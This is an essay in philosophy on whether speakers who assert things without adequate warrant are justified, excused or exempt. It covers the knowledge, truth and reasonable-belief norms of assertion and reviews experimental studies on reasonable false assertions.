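# Excuse and justification for assertions made without adequate epistemic warrant

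## Assertion, warrant and the defences open to a speaker

An assertion is a speech act that presents something as true and makes the speaker answerable for its truth. Saying that the train leaves at ten past nine is an assertion, but asking when it leaves or wishing that it would leave is not. Because other people act on what they hear, a speaker needs epistemic warrant for what she asserts. Depending on the theory, this warrant is evidence, a well-founded belief or knowledge.

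People often assert things without adequate warrant and defend themselves when somebody objects. They may say that they were misled, that they had no time to check, that somebody threatened them, or that an employer told them what to say and paid them to say it. A speaker who offers such a defence may mean that speaking was right in the circumstances, which is a justification. Or she may concede that it was wrong but deny that she is to blame, which is an excuse. Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers have long used this distinction, but epistemologists have used it much less. Littlejohn, in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, complains that a typical epistemology course never discusses it.

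### What a speaker takes on

A speaker can utter a declarative sentence without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street", where the speaker utters the words "it is raining" but leaves open whether it is. An actor who announces on stage that he is in the biology department does not invite the audience to believe that he thinks so. Presenting something as true is not enough for assertion either, since in some sense a person who guesses or conjectures does that too. On an influential view, which Marsili takes as his starting point in *The definition of assertion*, a speaker who asserts something also commits herself to its truth.

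Ordinary conversation suggests what an assertion commits a speaker to. A hearer may nearly always ask "How do you know?", even if the speaker has not mentioned knowing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* points out that she cannot dismiss the question by replying that she never claimed to know. If she falls back on "I think so", her hearers take her to have replaced her claim with a weaker one. Timothy Williamson, whose work from 1996 onwards started the current debate, compares asserting what one does not know to giving an order without the authority to do so.

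The norm of assertion is the rule that sets what warrant an assertion requires. A speaker who breaks it commits a violation, but she is at fault only if she is to blame for the violation. She can therefore admit the violation and contest the fault. Some philosophers doubt that assertion has a norm of its own. Herman Cappelen thinks that general norms of prudence, etiquette and morality explain whatever needs explaining. Even if he is right, hearers can fairly complain about someone who talks without grounds, and she will still need a defence, though the rule she is accused of breaking will be a more general one.

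### How much warrant the norm requires

Philosophers who accept a norm of assertion disagree about its content. There are four main candidates:

- The knowledge norm: one must assert something only if one knows it.
- The truth norm: one must assert something only if it is true.
- The reasonable-belief norm, or norm of evidential justification: one must assert something only if one's evidence makes it reasonable to believe it.
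- The belief norm: one must assert something only if one believes it.

Gerken and Petersen's survey, *Epistemic norms of assertion and action*, associates the knowledge norm chiefly with Williamson, the truth norm with Matthew Weiner, the reasonable-belief norm with Jennifer Lackey and Igor Douven, and the belief norm with Kent Bach. Jason Stanley sets a stricter standard, certainty. Gerken and Sanford Goldberg let the required degree of warrant vary with the conversation, so that a remark over dinner needs less warrant than an answer in a consulting room.

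Whether a speaker needs a defence depends on which norm governs assertion. Suppose a traveller reads the departure board and tells a stranger that the Leeds train leaves from platform four. Station staff moved it to platform six a minute earlier, and the board has not yet been updated. The traveller's statement is false, though she believes it and has excellent evidence for it. Under the belief norm and the reasonable-belief norm, she has done nothing wrong and needs no defence. Under the truth norm and the knowledge norm, she has violated the norm, and the only open question is what defence she has. Defenders of the knowledge norm usually answer that she is merely excused, while their critics argue that she did nothing that needs an excuse.

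The best evidence for the knowledge norm is linguistic, and Benton's *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* collects a great deal of it. "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" work as the same request. A person who cannot answer says "I don't know", even when nobody asked what she knows. And "It is raining but I do not know it is" sounds absurd even though it could easily be true. If asserting that it is raining represents the speaker as knowing it, the second half contradicts what she conveyed with the first.

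This argument probably supports the knowledge norm less strongly than Benton thinks. Gerken and Petersen report the objection that "Are you certain?" is also a natural response to an assertion, in which case the same method would support a certainty norm. Where nobody expects knowledge, as at a horse race, it is fairly natural to ask someone whether she has a reasonable belief about the winner. Defenders of weaker norms also explain the odd sentences in their own ways, usually by appealing to general rules of helpful conversation. One such rule is Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should not say things for which she lacks adequate evidence, but Benton reads this maxim as an implicit knowledge norm.

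The dispute matters most for speakers like the traveller, who had good evidence and bad luck, and much less for a speaker who had hardly any evidence. She violates both the knowledge norm and the reasonable-belief norm. She violates the truth norm only if she is wrong, but its defenders derive from it a secondary requirement of evidence, since a speaker who aims to say only what is true should have some grounds. A sincere speaker satisfies Bach's belief norm, but he adds that one ought not to believe what one does not know, so his objection is that she should not have held the belief.

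### Lies, guesses and evidence without belief

A speaker can lack warrant without being dishonest, because she can believe what she says without having adequate evidence for it. She can also have the evidence without the belief, or have both, or neither.

| | Adequate evidence | No adequate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes it** | Ordinary well-founded assertion | Sincere assertion without evidence |
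| **Does not believe it** | Evidence without belief (a "selfless" assertion) | The typical lie; also the bluff of someone with no view either way |

A liar asserts what she believes to be false, so she always belongs in the bottom row. The less familiar bottom left cell includes what Lackey calls "selfless assertion", in which a speaker has evidence good enough for knowledge and appreciates its strength, but fails to believe the conclusion for reasons unrelated to the evidence. For example, a doctor who has read the scans may be unable to believe that her old teacher is dying, yet correctly tell his family that he is. Lackey thinks such a speaker does nothing wrong, so her norm requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts, whether or not she does believe it.

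A liar can accidentally assert something that is reasonable for her to believe, if she wrongly disbelieves what her evidence supports and asserts it in order to deceive. She still violates the second clause of Lackey's norm, which requires a speaker to make an assertion at least partly because it is reasonable to believe it, since she speaks for some other reason.

The belief norm permits every assertion in the top row, and the reasonable-belief norm permits every assertion in the left column (given that second clause). The knowledge norm permits only assertions in the top left cell, and not all of those, because a well-supported belief may still be false or true by luck. Whether the truth norm permits an assertion doesn't depend on its place in the table, since a wild guess can be true, and so can a lie if the speaker is mistaken about the facts.

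Most of the hard questions about defences arise in the top right cell, and an invented case illustrates them. A family about to move into a house asks a surveyor whether the roof is safe. She has not inspected it, although she has a ladder in her van and a free afternoon. Nobody has threatened her or told her what to say, and her fee is the same whatever she answers. She supposes the roof is sound because most roofs are, and she says, "The roof is safe." In fact one of the beams is rotten at the core, and the family moves in.

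In this base version, the surveyor is merely careless. She isn't lying, because she believes what she says. But it is false and she has almost no evidence for it, so she has violated every norm on the list except the bare belief norm. Changing one fact at a time (a threat, an instruction, an emergency, a larger fee) shows how each change affects the violation and the fault.

### Justification and excuse

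The standard account of the difference between justification and excuse comes from J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956–7). Someone accused of doing something bad, wrong or inept can justify the act by accepting responsibility for it and arguing that it was good, sensible or at least permissible in the special circumstances. Or he can offer an excuse, in which he admits that the act was bad but accepts only partial responsibility, or none. He argues that it is unfair to say without qualification that he did it, because somebody nudged him, or it was partly an accident, or he was really doing something else.

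In Austin's example, two people have each dropped a tea-tray. One explains that an emotional storm was about to break out and the crash averted it. The other explains that there was a wasp. The damage is the same, and both defend themselves by telling more of the story, but only the first gives a reason for dropping the tray.

Austin notes in a footnote that blaming someone for breaking a vase can mean mainly disapproving of the breaking or mainly holding him responsible for it. A speaker answers the disapproval with a justification and the charge of responsibility with an excuse. People who hear the wrong kind of defence therefore often feel that the speaker has missed the point. For example, a surveyor who explains how tired she was has not answered a family that wants to know whether anybody should ever say such a thing.

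The same words can offer an excuse or a justification. In Austin's example, "He provoked me" may mean that he roused a passion in me, so that I was not acting wholly of my own accord, or that I was entitled to retaliate after such an injury. Similarly, a speaker who says "I had to tell them something" may mean that she lost her head under questioning, or that silence would have done more harm than an unsupported answer.

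Criminal lawyers also distinguish justification from excuse. A man who breaks into a burning house to rescue a child has a justification, while one who breaks in because he reasonably but wrongly thinks the house is on fire has an excuse. In *State v. Leidholm* (1983), the Supreme Court of North Dakota explained that a justified act is lawful and proper, whereas a court that excuses a defendant treats his act as criminal but acquits him because he believed in circumstances that would have justified it. But the American Law Institute, which drafted the Model Penal Code as a template for state legislation, was sceptical that anyone could draw a fine line between the two.

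Austin recommended the law as a source of cases but warned against adopting its categories wholesale. A court must reach a verdict of guilty or not guilty, fit every plea under one of a limited number of inherited headings, and follow precedent. A family deciding what to think of its surveyor does not have to do any of these things. The mistaken rescuer shows why this matters, because philosophers dispute whether the classification that the North Dakota court applied to him fits the case of the traveller and the departure board.

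Some ways of escaping the consequences of an act are neither justifications nor excuses. In *Excuses, Excuses*, Baron observes that justifications and excuses both exculpate, but diplomatic immunity does not, since the diplomat avoids trial and we may still think as badly of him as before. She also distinguishes excusing from forgiving and pardoning; a person who asks for forgiveness has usually stopped defending herself.

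### The speaker who cannot be held to the norm

Austin divides defences into justifications and excuses, but some fit neither category well. If a four-year-old tells his family that the roof is safe, he has not done the right thing, but it would be strange to say that he has a good excuse.

The distinction needed here goes back to *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963), which sorts the considerations that soften resentment into two groups. The first includes pleas such as "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". Someone who accepts one of these stops resenting the agent for this injury but still treats him as a fully responsible person. The second group includes "He's only a child" and the more temporary "He wasn't himself". These change our view of the agent as well as the act. We stop reasoning and quarrelling with him, at least in part, and start to think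 about managing, treating or training him, which Strawson calls taking the objective attitude.

Later writers call pleas of the first kind excuses and pleas of the second kind exemptions. Littlejohn attributes to Strawson a scheme of three defences: justification, excuse and exemption. This gives Strawson slightly too much credit, because his first group also includes "It was the only way", said of someone who reluctantly caused an injury for reasons that acceptably overrode his reluctance. On Austin's account, that is a justification. The threefold scheme combines Austin's distinction between justification and excuse with Strawson's distinction between the two kinds of plea.

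An excuse is worth having even though it falls short of a justification. On Littlejohn's account, a person who offers an excuse concedes that there was not sufficient reason to do what she did, and that she had the rational capacities that make it fair to hold her to account. He gives the example of a woman who uses force against an abusive partner because all her evidence indicates that she is in mortal danger, when the threat is only apparent. It would be degrading to make her argue that she was like an infant or a mentally ill person, but she would have no other defence if incapacity were the only alternative to justification. An excuse lets her defend herself as a competent adult. Competent speakers who say things they should not have said need excuses for the same reason.

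### Five defences and how to tell them apart

With one defence added at each end, the scheme covers everything that a speaker accused of asserting without warrant is likely to plead:

- Nullification: the words did not count as an assertion, so the speaker did not break the norm of assertion.
- Exemption: the speaker is not the kind of agent whom others can hold to the norm.
- Justification: the speaker lacked warrant, but asserting was permissible in the circumstances.
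- Excuse: asserting was wrong, but the speaker is not to blame, or not wholly.
- Mitigation: asserting was wrong and the speaker is to blame, but less than the bare accusation suggests.

A plea is nullification rather than exemption if a fully competent adult uttering the same words in the same setting would not have asserted anything either. The actor's line meets this test, and so does the first half of "If the roof is safe, we can move in on Monday". The child's remark does not, since an adult who said the same thing to the family would have been telling them something. Austin also counted some other utterances as void, such as a statement about the present King of France when there is no such person. Coerced speech is a less clear case, since it is disputed whether it is assertion at all.

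An exemption, if it holds, covers more or less everything a speaker says while she is in the relevant condition, whether that is childhood or an hour under hypnosis, whereas a justification covers only a single assertion.

The border between justification and excuse is the most contested of the four. A workable test is to ask whether the plea would have made sense as advice before the act. A sensible friend might advise, "Say it, because otherwise they will run back into the fire." She would not advise, "Say it, because you will be confused and exhausted," although confusion and exhaustion may be very good reasons for going easy on the speaker afterwards. The test assumes that the friend knows the facts, but it is unclear whether she should know more than the speaker could have known, which is the same difficulty that reasonable mistakes raise.

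A justification, in this sense, makes an assertion permissible on the whole even though the speaker still lacks warrant and violates the epistemic requirement. Gerken and Petersen note that an assertion may meet the epistemic requirements and still fail others. Conversely, a speaker may fail the epistemic requirement but have sufficient reason of another kind to speak. The justification of an act is therefore different from the evidential justification of a belief. A person who shouts whatever will stop a crowd from running into a fire may be justified in shouting it without having any evidence that it is true.

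If a speaker would still be partly to blame even if everything in her plea were true, the plea is mitigation rather than a full excuse. This is usually the case. Austin thought that few excuses get us off completely and that the average one gets us "only out of the fire into the frying pan". He says mitigation hovers between partial justification and partial excuse. It covers both the speaker who had some reason to answer at once, though not enough, and the speaker whose judgement was impaired, though not badly. Criminal courts treat impaired capacity similarly. They are reluctant to accept it as a complete defence and much readier to consider it in sentencing.

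None of the five defences helps the surveyor in the base version. The family asked her a serious question and she answered seriously, so she made an assertion. She is a competent adult and an expert. No sensible friend would have advised her to call the roof safe before looking at it, when an inspection would have taken only part of a free afternoon and she could truthfully have said "I haven't been up there yet". Her ignorance of the beam does not excuse her either. As Littlejohn points out, ignorance does not always excuse, and it does not when it is the person's own fault; she knew that she had not looked. She was not tired, hurried or under pressure, so she has no mitigating circumstances.

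She can say that she was careless but did not lie. Austin has some sympathy with pleas of this sort (clumsiness may be the best defence available for breaking a dish), and hers would be a good answer to an accusation of lying. But the family accuses her of telling them that a roof was safe when she had no idea whether it was, and by pleading carelessness she admits to that.

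## Whether a reasonable mistake is permitted or only excused

Suppose the surveyor has an inspection report when the family asks whether the roof is safe. The report is on the letterhead of an engineering firm she has relied on for years, the measurements look right, and when she rings the firm, somebody confirms that the inspection took place. In fact, the seller forged the report and bribed the person who answered the phone. The forgery would have fooled any competent surveyor. She tells the family, "The roof is safe," and they move in under the rotten beam.

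Hardly anyone would blame her, but philosophers disagree about her case just as they do about the traveller with the departure board. Critics of the knowledge norm think that she did nothing wrong as a speaker, while its defenders think that the forgery merely excuses her. If the defenders are right, excuses are very common, because every careful and honest speaker who turns out to be mistaken needs one.

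### The argument from reasonable mistakes

Critics of the knowledge norm use cases like this one as counterexamples. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the knowledge norm is correct, it is improper to assert something that one does not know.
2. The surveyor does not know that the roof is safe, because it is not safe.
3. So if the knowledge norm is correct, her assertion was improper.
4. But her assertion was not improper.
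5. So the knowledge norm is not correct.

Premise 1 restates the norm, and premise 2 is secure because nobody can know something false, so the argument depends on premise 4. Some critics find this premise obvious. Turri (2016), in *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, a defence of the knowledge norm, quotes the claim that there is "no intuitive sense" in which a reasonable false assertion is improper. Other critics argue for the premise, usually starting from the fact that nobody would blame the speaker. As Turri and Blouw (2015) reconstruct the reasoning in *Excuse Validation*, a speaker who says something false on good evidence is not blameworthy, so she has probably not broken a rule.

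The same argument counts against the truth norm, and a slightly different case counts against the knowledge norm alone. *No Need for Excuses* (Schechter 2017) adapts an example from Bertrand Russell. Jones sees that his trusty wall clock shows 2:05 and tells someone the time. It is 2:05, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Jones's belief is true and he has good evidence for it, yet most philosophers would deny that he knows the time. They call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. The surveyor would be in a Gettier case if the forged report had happened to describe a sound roof.

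### The excuse manoeuvre

Defenders of the knowledge norm reply by rejecting premise 4. They agree that nobody should blame the surveyor, but they think she still broke the norm, and that people who find her assertion proper are mistaking an excuse for permission. Williamson, Keith DeRose, John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley have replied in roughly this way. Their critics call this reply the excuse manoeuvre.

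In Schechter's example of this familiar kind of excuse, a man promises to collect a friend from the airport, but his car breaks down on the way through no fault of his own. He breaks a promise that still binds him, but he is not to blame. The driver could not keep his promise, whereas the surveyor could easily have obeyed the knowledge norm by saying nothing, or by telling the family only that she had read a favourable report. Her excuse therefore has to come from her ignorance. Since ignorance does not always excuse, defenders need to specify when it does.

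DeRose offered a condition in 2002, when he distinguished two ways in which an assertion can be proper. Boult, in *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction*, explains them as follows:

- Primary propriety: the speaker complies with the norm of assertion.
- Secondary propriety: the speaker reasonably believes that she complies with it.

Under the knowledge norm, a speaker has secondary propriety when she reasonably believes that she knows what she is asserting. The surveyor with the forged report meets this condition, although she lacks primary propriety. The careless surveyor, who never looked at the roof or at any report, has neither, because she had no good reason to think that she knew. Conversely, a quiz contestant who remembers the date of a battle but reasonably thinks she is guessing has primary propriety without secondary propriety, if remembering the date is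 enough for knowing it.

Boult points out that DeRose himself does not call secondary propriety an excuse, but Schechter thinks the difference is only one of terminology.

### Whether the surveyor needs an excuse

Lackey rejects DeRose's distinction and, as Boult notes, appeals to excuses in arguing against it. Such an appeal might use the case of a driver who is doing 60 in a 55 zone because her faulty speedometer shows 55. She reasonably believes that she is obeying the law. We would ordinarily say that she was speeding but has a good excuse, and it would be odd to add that her driving was legal in a secondary sense.

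Lackey also thinks, as Douven does, that speakers like the surveyor do not need an excuse. Together, the two points create a dilemma for DeRose. If secondary propriety is more than an excuse, the speeding driver does not seem to have it. If it is only an excuse, DeRose is excusing the surveyor for an assertion that, in Lackey's view, needs no excuse.

A defender can give up the word "propriety" and say that the surveyor is like the driver. Schechter, who agrees with Lackey that the surveyor needs no excuse, concedes that this reply is open. He does not think our intuitions are clear enough to settle whether such speakers are excused or did nothing wrong, so critics have to argue for their answer. Intuition is a poor guide here because norms of assertion are not enacted in law, so we can't look one up to confirm that the surveyor broke it, as we can with the driver and the speed limit.

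Jessica Brown and Jonathan Kvanvig have tried to supply independent evidence. They observe that speakers who make reasonable mistakes do not owe their hearers an apology, and infer that these speakers have not violated a norm. Littlejohn and Aidan McGlynn answer that an excused violation typically doesn't call for an apology. The surveyor might well tell the family she is sorry, but people also say this when they only regret what happened, so apologies are weak evidence either way.

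### Children who cannot think about what they know

Gerken objects that secondary propriety requires a higher-order belief. He first raised the problem for a knowledge norm of action, but it also applies to assertion. Suppose that a small child sees a realistic fake apple on the table and says, "There's an apple." The child is as innocent as the surveyor. But his assertion has secondary propriety only if he reasonably believes that he knows there is an apple, and he may be too young to have that thought. Gerken's evidence is that small children fail false-belief tests, in which they must predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. He concludes that they lack the concept of belief, and takes this to suggest that they cannot think of themselves as knowing things either.

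DeRose's condition therefore does not explain why the child is blameless. Gerken argues that if defenders of the knowledge norm excuse him anyway, they do so only to rescue the norm, which makes the excuse ad hoc.

Defenders can weaken the condition so that the child needs only evidence that would make it reasonable to believe that he knows, whether or not he can form that belief. Gerken anticipated this response. He answered that we usually excuse people because they did something commendable in unlucky circumstances, and the child deserves no credit for evidence he cannot use to form that belief. Boult finds this answer compelling, but Schechter is more sympathetic to the weakened condition. Schechter also suggests that small children might be exempt from needing the higher-order belief, so that something less is enough for them. This is plausible for the child, but it gives him and the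 surveyor different defences for what looks like the same innocent mistake.

A simpler response is to stop requiring the higher-order belief of anyone. Then the surveyor's excuse is that she reasonably believed the roof was safe, and the child's is that he reasonably believed there was an apple. Williamson's account, on which an excused speaker does what someone disposed to obey the norm would do, also doesn't require speakers to think about their own knowledge. So Gerken's objection probably defeats DeRose's formulation, but it doesn't defeat the excuse manoeuvre itself.

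If reasonable belief in what one asserts is enough for an excuse, as the simpler response holds, the knowledge norm excuses roughly the same speakers whom the reasonable-belief norm permits to speak. Defenders of the two norms will then agree about who is to blame, so facts about blame cannot show which norm is right.

### Whether she ought to have said it

Schechter therefore relies on what Jones ought to do. If somebody asks Jones the time, and he has no reason to be uncooperative, he ought to answer that it is 2:05, and we could criticise him if he refused. An excuse can explain why he is not to blame for speaking, but not why he ought to speak. Similarly, the family could reasonably have complained if the surveyor had read a thorough and apparently genuine report and then told them that she had no idea about the roof.

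Defenders might say that another norm, such as politeness, explains the obligation. Schechter replies that "I'm very sorry, I cannot help" would be just as polite. He adds that if Jones noticed a stranger frantically looking for a clock, it would be good for him to speak up even without being asked. A norm of helpfulness fits these cases better. But if helpfulness explains why Jones should speak, it might also explain the linguistic evidence for the knowledge norm, leaving nothing for the knowledge norm to explain. Defenders could avoid this by showing that helpfulness does not explain that evidence.

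Schechter's main argument concerns how strong the obligation is. Defenders might derive it from the knowledge norm by way of helpfulness, so that Jones ought to say what a helpful person who normally asserts only what she knows would say in his place. Williamson's account allows this, but he accepts that derived norms have less force than the original. In Schechter's example, Smith, who knows his neighbourhood well, gives a passer-by directions to Thayer Street on Monday. On Tuesday, unknown to Smith, a broken water main has closed a street on the route. On Wednesday the street is open again. On Monday and Wednesday Smith knows that his directions are right, but on Tuesday he does not. Yet he ought to give the same directions each day, and refusing would be equally bad, and bad in the same way, each time. If Tuesday's obligation came from a derived norm, we should expect it to be weaker.

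Defenders could answer that "ought" can be relative to the facts or to a person's evidence. A friend who knew about the water main would not advise Smith to send anyone down the closed street, and a friend who knew about the forgery would not advise the surveyor to call the roof safe. Relative to the facts, neither Smith nor the surveyor ought to speak. The equally strong obligations that Schechter describes are relative to Smith's evidence, which is the same on all three days. A defender can accept those obligations and still hold that the knowledge norm concerns the facts.

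But this answer makes the norm less useful to the people it governs. A surveyor deceived by a forgery cannot tell that she lacks knowledge, so she cannot act on the difference between the knowledge norm and the reasonable-belief norm. If the family wants to judge her conduct, the obligation that depends on her evidence seems more relevant.

Schechter takes his reasoning further than most other critics would. In his example, Robinson firmly believes, out of wishful thinking, that there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa. Schechter thinks that if somebody asks Robinson whether there is life beyond the Earth, he ought to say there is. Robinson's belief is unjustified, but in Schechter's view that does not make his assertion improper. By the same reasoning, the careless surveyor's assertion would be proper, and the family could complain only about her belief. That is hard to accept, since the family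 asked her for information and she passed on a guess. Schechter acknowledges that few philosophers share his view of such cases, but his argument from Jones and Smith does not depend on it.

### Turri's watch collector

Since philosophers' intuitions conflict, some researchers have put the cases to people without philosophical training. John Turri began this work with a 2013 study. His participants read about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory of them, which is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and she finds one listed in the inventory. Half the participants then learned that the inventory was right about this watch, and half that it was wrong. Turri asked all of them whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch.

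When the inventory was wrong, over 80% of participants said that she should not tell him, compared with 3% when it was right. The pattern was the same whether the person asking was an idly curious neighbour or a federal prosecutor, and also when the inventory wrongly showed that Maria did not own the watch, so that the false answer would have been "I don't have one." In another version, participants said in their own words what Maria should say. When the inventory was wrong, they most often answered that she should say she "probably" has one.

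These results support a norm that requires at least truth. Turri has also tested more directly whether assertion requires knowledge. In one experiment, someone asks Mallory whether avocados contain vitamin K, and participants mostly agreed that Mallory should say they do if he knew it, but not if he didn't. In another, Turri and his colleagues found that knowledge was a better predictor than belief, truth or certainty of whether people thought a speaker should assert something.

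Gettier cases are harder to interpret. In Turri's story, Sarah sees a real barn from her car in an area full of fake barn fronts built for a film. Philosophers often deny that she knows it is a barn. An overwhelming majority of Turri's participants said both that she knew and that she should say so, which fits the knowledge norm. Kneer (2018), in *The norm of assertion*, criticises the answer options Turri used for Gettier cases. Participants had to choose one of four combinations, such as "did not know but should assert". Kneer suspects that people avoid this combination because saying that someone doesn't know something tends to suggest that she had no good reason to believe it.

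### Excuse validation

If ordinary speakers disapprove of reasonable false assertions, defenders of the view that such assertions are only excused need to explain why so many philosophers think nothing is wrong with them. Turri and Blouw propose that people who want to avoid blaming somebody unfairly will deny that he broke a rule, even when he plainly did, a tendency they call excuse validation.

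They tested the idea with five stories about people who break a rule through no fault of their own. One is about Doreen, the driver with the faulty speedometer. In another, a chess player takes 45 seconds over a move because a rival has altered his copy of the rules, which allow only 30. In the story about assertion, Robert buys what he takes to be an 1804 silver dollar, but the dealer has cheated him with an altered coin from 1904. Robert then tells his dinner guests that there is an 1804 dollar in the display.

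Of 153 American participants, 92% said that the person in their story should not be criticised, but only half (45% for Doreen and 53% for Robert) agreed that there was "a sense in which it is incorrect" to do what the person did. In a second experiment with 150 participants, Turri and Blouw asked whether the person broke the rules, and 56% said yes. But when 95 participants read bare descriptions of the chess player, some of which said only that he was mistaken or that somebody had tricked him, all but two agreed that he broke the rules. The detailed story of how he was deceived seems to make people less willing to say so.

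Turri asks in *Excuse Validation: A Cross-cultural Study*, "If someone unintentionally breaks the rules, do they break the rules?" The answer to the general question is plainly yes, yet about half of people say no when they consider particular examples. This effect largely disappears if people can acknowledge the excuse in their answer. Offered a choice between "unintentionally broke the rules" and "did not break the rules", 91% of 58 participants chose the first. In another experiment, a naval technician sends the wrong signal because of a misprint in his manual. Of 71 participants, 29 said that he did not break the rules and then, on the next screen, that he broke them unintentionally. It made no significant difference whether the wrong signal started a war or only meant that somebody had to update a database.

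These experiments show that people sometimes deny a violation to be fair to the person who committed it. Philosophers who find nothing wrong with the surveyor's assertion may be doing the same. However, Robert's story contains no rule, whereas Doreen's gives the speed limit and the chess player's gives the time limit. Turri and Blouw count Robert as a rule-breaker because they think false assertions break a rule, which is the point in dispute.

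When they let another 58 participants tick every accurate description, 97% of those who read about Robert ticked "unintentionally broke the rules". This may be weaker evidence for a norm of truth than it appears, because the options did not include "said something false unintentionally". The story mentioned no rule, so some participants may have ticked the closest available option to show that Robert got the coin wrong.

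### How the word "should" affects the answers

Turri asked what Maria *should* say, but the norm of assertion concerns what she *may* say, and Kneer points out that these are different questions. If you should wear a suit to a wedding, you may wear one, but you might also be permitted to wear jeans even if it isn't true that you should. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, reports an argument by Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann that "should" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either that a rule requires an act or that the act will achieve the person's aim. Maria's aim is to tell the truth. Participants, like the well-informed friend, know that the inventory is wrong, so they might say that she shouldn't mention the watch simply because she would fail to tell the truth.

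Turri defends his reading by arguing that "should" in these answers expresses something close to permission. One of his reasons is that people respond to reasonable false assertions with excuse validation, which as far as he knows occurs only when somebody has done something forbidden. This assumes that people who accept the assertions are excusing a violation, which his critics deny.

Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) repeated Turri's experiment almost word for word and asked participants what they had meant. Of 202 participants, 180 (89%) said that Maria should not tell her guest she has the watch. Half of these 180 then picked any reasons that applied from a list. 91% picked that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth, 10% that she would violate the norms of conversation, and 2% that the guest would face bad consequences. The other half had to choose between two answers, and 64% said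 that she would fail in her intention without violating a rule, while 35% said that she would fail and also violate one. Most participants evidently did not have a rule in mind, as Graham says. But the share who thought she would violate a rule was more than three times as high in the group asked about it directly.

Changing the question reverses the main result. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel (2019), whose study Graham also describes, found that 69% of participants thought Maria should not tell her guest she has the watch, while 19% thought she should. When they put the story in the past tense and asked whether she was *permitted* to, 77% said yes and 14% said no. Marsili and Wiegmann kept the word "should" but asked about an assertion Maria had already made, when it was too late to advise her. Half of their 200 participants were given the statement that she should have told her guest she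 had the watch, and 82% agreed. The other half were given the statement that she should *not* have told him, and 73% disagreed. In three further stories, about the origin of some coffee, a friend's car and a band's concert, around 90% rejected the statement that the speaker should not have made a reasonable but false assertion.

In one of Kneer's new cases, June reads the time from a station clock and a friend on the phone asks her what time it is. The clock is either working, broken but right by coincidence, or broken and wrong. After exclusions, 337 American participants answered. When the clock was wrong, 65% said that June should say it was half past five, and 85% said that she was permitted to say it or that it was appropriate. When the clock was right by coincidence, over 90% accepted the assertion however the question was worded, although only about a third thought that June knew the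 time. This result counts against the knowledge norm even if assertions must be true. A second experiment, with 350 participants, concerned Bob, who does not realise that his friend Jill has replaced her American car with a German one. In this case, 65% thought that Bob should say she drives an American car, and 90% thought that it would be appropriate.

| Study | Case | Question about a reasonable false assertion | Share accepting it |
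|---|---|---|---|
| Turri | Watch | Should she say it? | Under 20% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Watch | Should she say it? | 19% |
| Marsili and Wiegmann | Watch | Should she say it? | 11% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Watch | Was she permitted to say it? | 77% |
| Marsili and Wiegmann | Watch | Should she (or should she not) have said it? | 78% |
| Kneer | Clock | Should she say it? | 65% |
| Kneer | Clock | Is it permitted or appropriate? | 85% |
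| Kneer | Car | Should he say it? | 65% |
| Kneer | Car | Is it appropriate? | 90% |

The wording clearly matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because most of Kneer's participants accepted false assertions even when he asked what the speaker should say. Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, found the same with the car story and the word "should" in three languages. Among 461 participants, 80% of those in the United States, 75% in Germany and 83% in Japan thought that Bob should make the false assertion.

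The watch story itself probably lowers the figure, perhaps because it ends by reminding participants that the inventory is sometimes wrong, and Maria could easily say that she "probably" has the watch, as many of Turri's participants suggested. People who read the time off a station clock rarely hedge in this way. If that is the reason, participants may have wanted Maria to make a more cautious assertion without holding her to a norm of truth.

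Kneer's second study, with 575 participants across the three countries, tested whether mere belief is enough. A woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. In one version he has found the flight in the departure list, and in the other he could not find it and has only a hunch. When he had found the flight, between 96% and 99% of participants in each country accepted his assertion. When he had only a hunch, 12% accepted it in the United States, 7% in Germany and 2% in Japan. Asking what Carlos "should have said" or what was "appropriate" made no significant difference. Most participants thought that Carlos believed what he said, so they were not treating him as a liar. These answers support the reasonable-belief norm over the bare belief norm and conflict with Schechter's verdict on Robinson.

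Turri has another reason to doubt that people apply a reasonable-belief norm. In related experiments, Mario, a personnel manager, consults a highly accurate list of employees. The overwhelming majority of participants rated his evidence as very good when the list was right, but very few did when it was wrong, even though Mario saw the same thing in both cases. If people think that evidence is worse when it misleads, a norm of good evidence may not protect the surveyor. Yet in Kneer's car study, the vast majority in all three countries thought that Bob's belief was justified even when it was false. So people do not always judge evidence by whether it leads to the truth, and Mario's case may, like Maria's, draw attention to the list's imperfection.

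### Asking people whether they are making excuses

Defenders still have one reply to the experiments with "permitted" and with the past tense. Participants who accept Maria's assertion might be validating an excuse, like those who denied that Doreen was speeding. To check, Marsili and Wiegmann asked the 155 participants who had accepted it to choose between two reasons. One was that "she violated the rules of conversation, but did so inadvertently". The other was that she did not violate them, given that she had the best reasons to believe that what she said was true. Of the 155 participants, 139 (90%) chose the second. Graham concludes that this refutes the excuse manoeuvre.

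The result is strong, but the choice participants were given was not quite fair. They were explaining why they agreed that Maria should have spoken, or disagreed that she should not have. Her breaking a rule would be a strange explanation for either answer, so people may have avoided that option. In the study of Robert's coin, 97% said that the speaker unintentionally broke the rules, but only 10% said so in the watch study, although the two speakers made the same kind of mistake. The watch study gave participants a good explanation for judging the speaker innocent, while the coin study gave them none.

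Marsili and Wiegmann also ran a version with better-matched options. Participants first chose whether Maria should not have told her guest about the watch or whether it was permissible, and 76% chose "permissible". Those participants then chose a reason. Of these, 74% chose the answer that her responsibility was to answer on the evidence available to her, so she did the right thing. The other 26% chose the answer that her responsibility was to say the truth, but she was excusable for getting it wrong. So over half of all participants thought that she had done the right thing, and about a fifth thought that she was excusable. Excuse validation may explain some of the approval that reasonable false assertions receive, but it does not seem to explain most of it.

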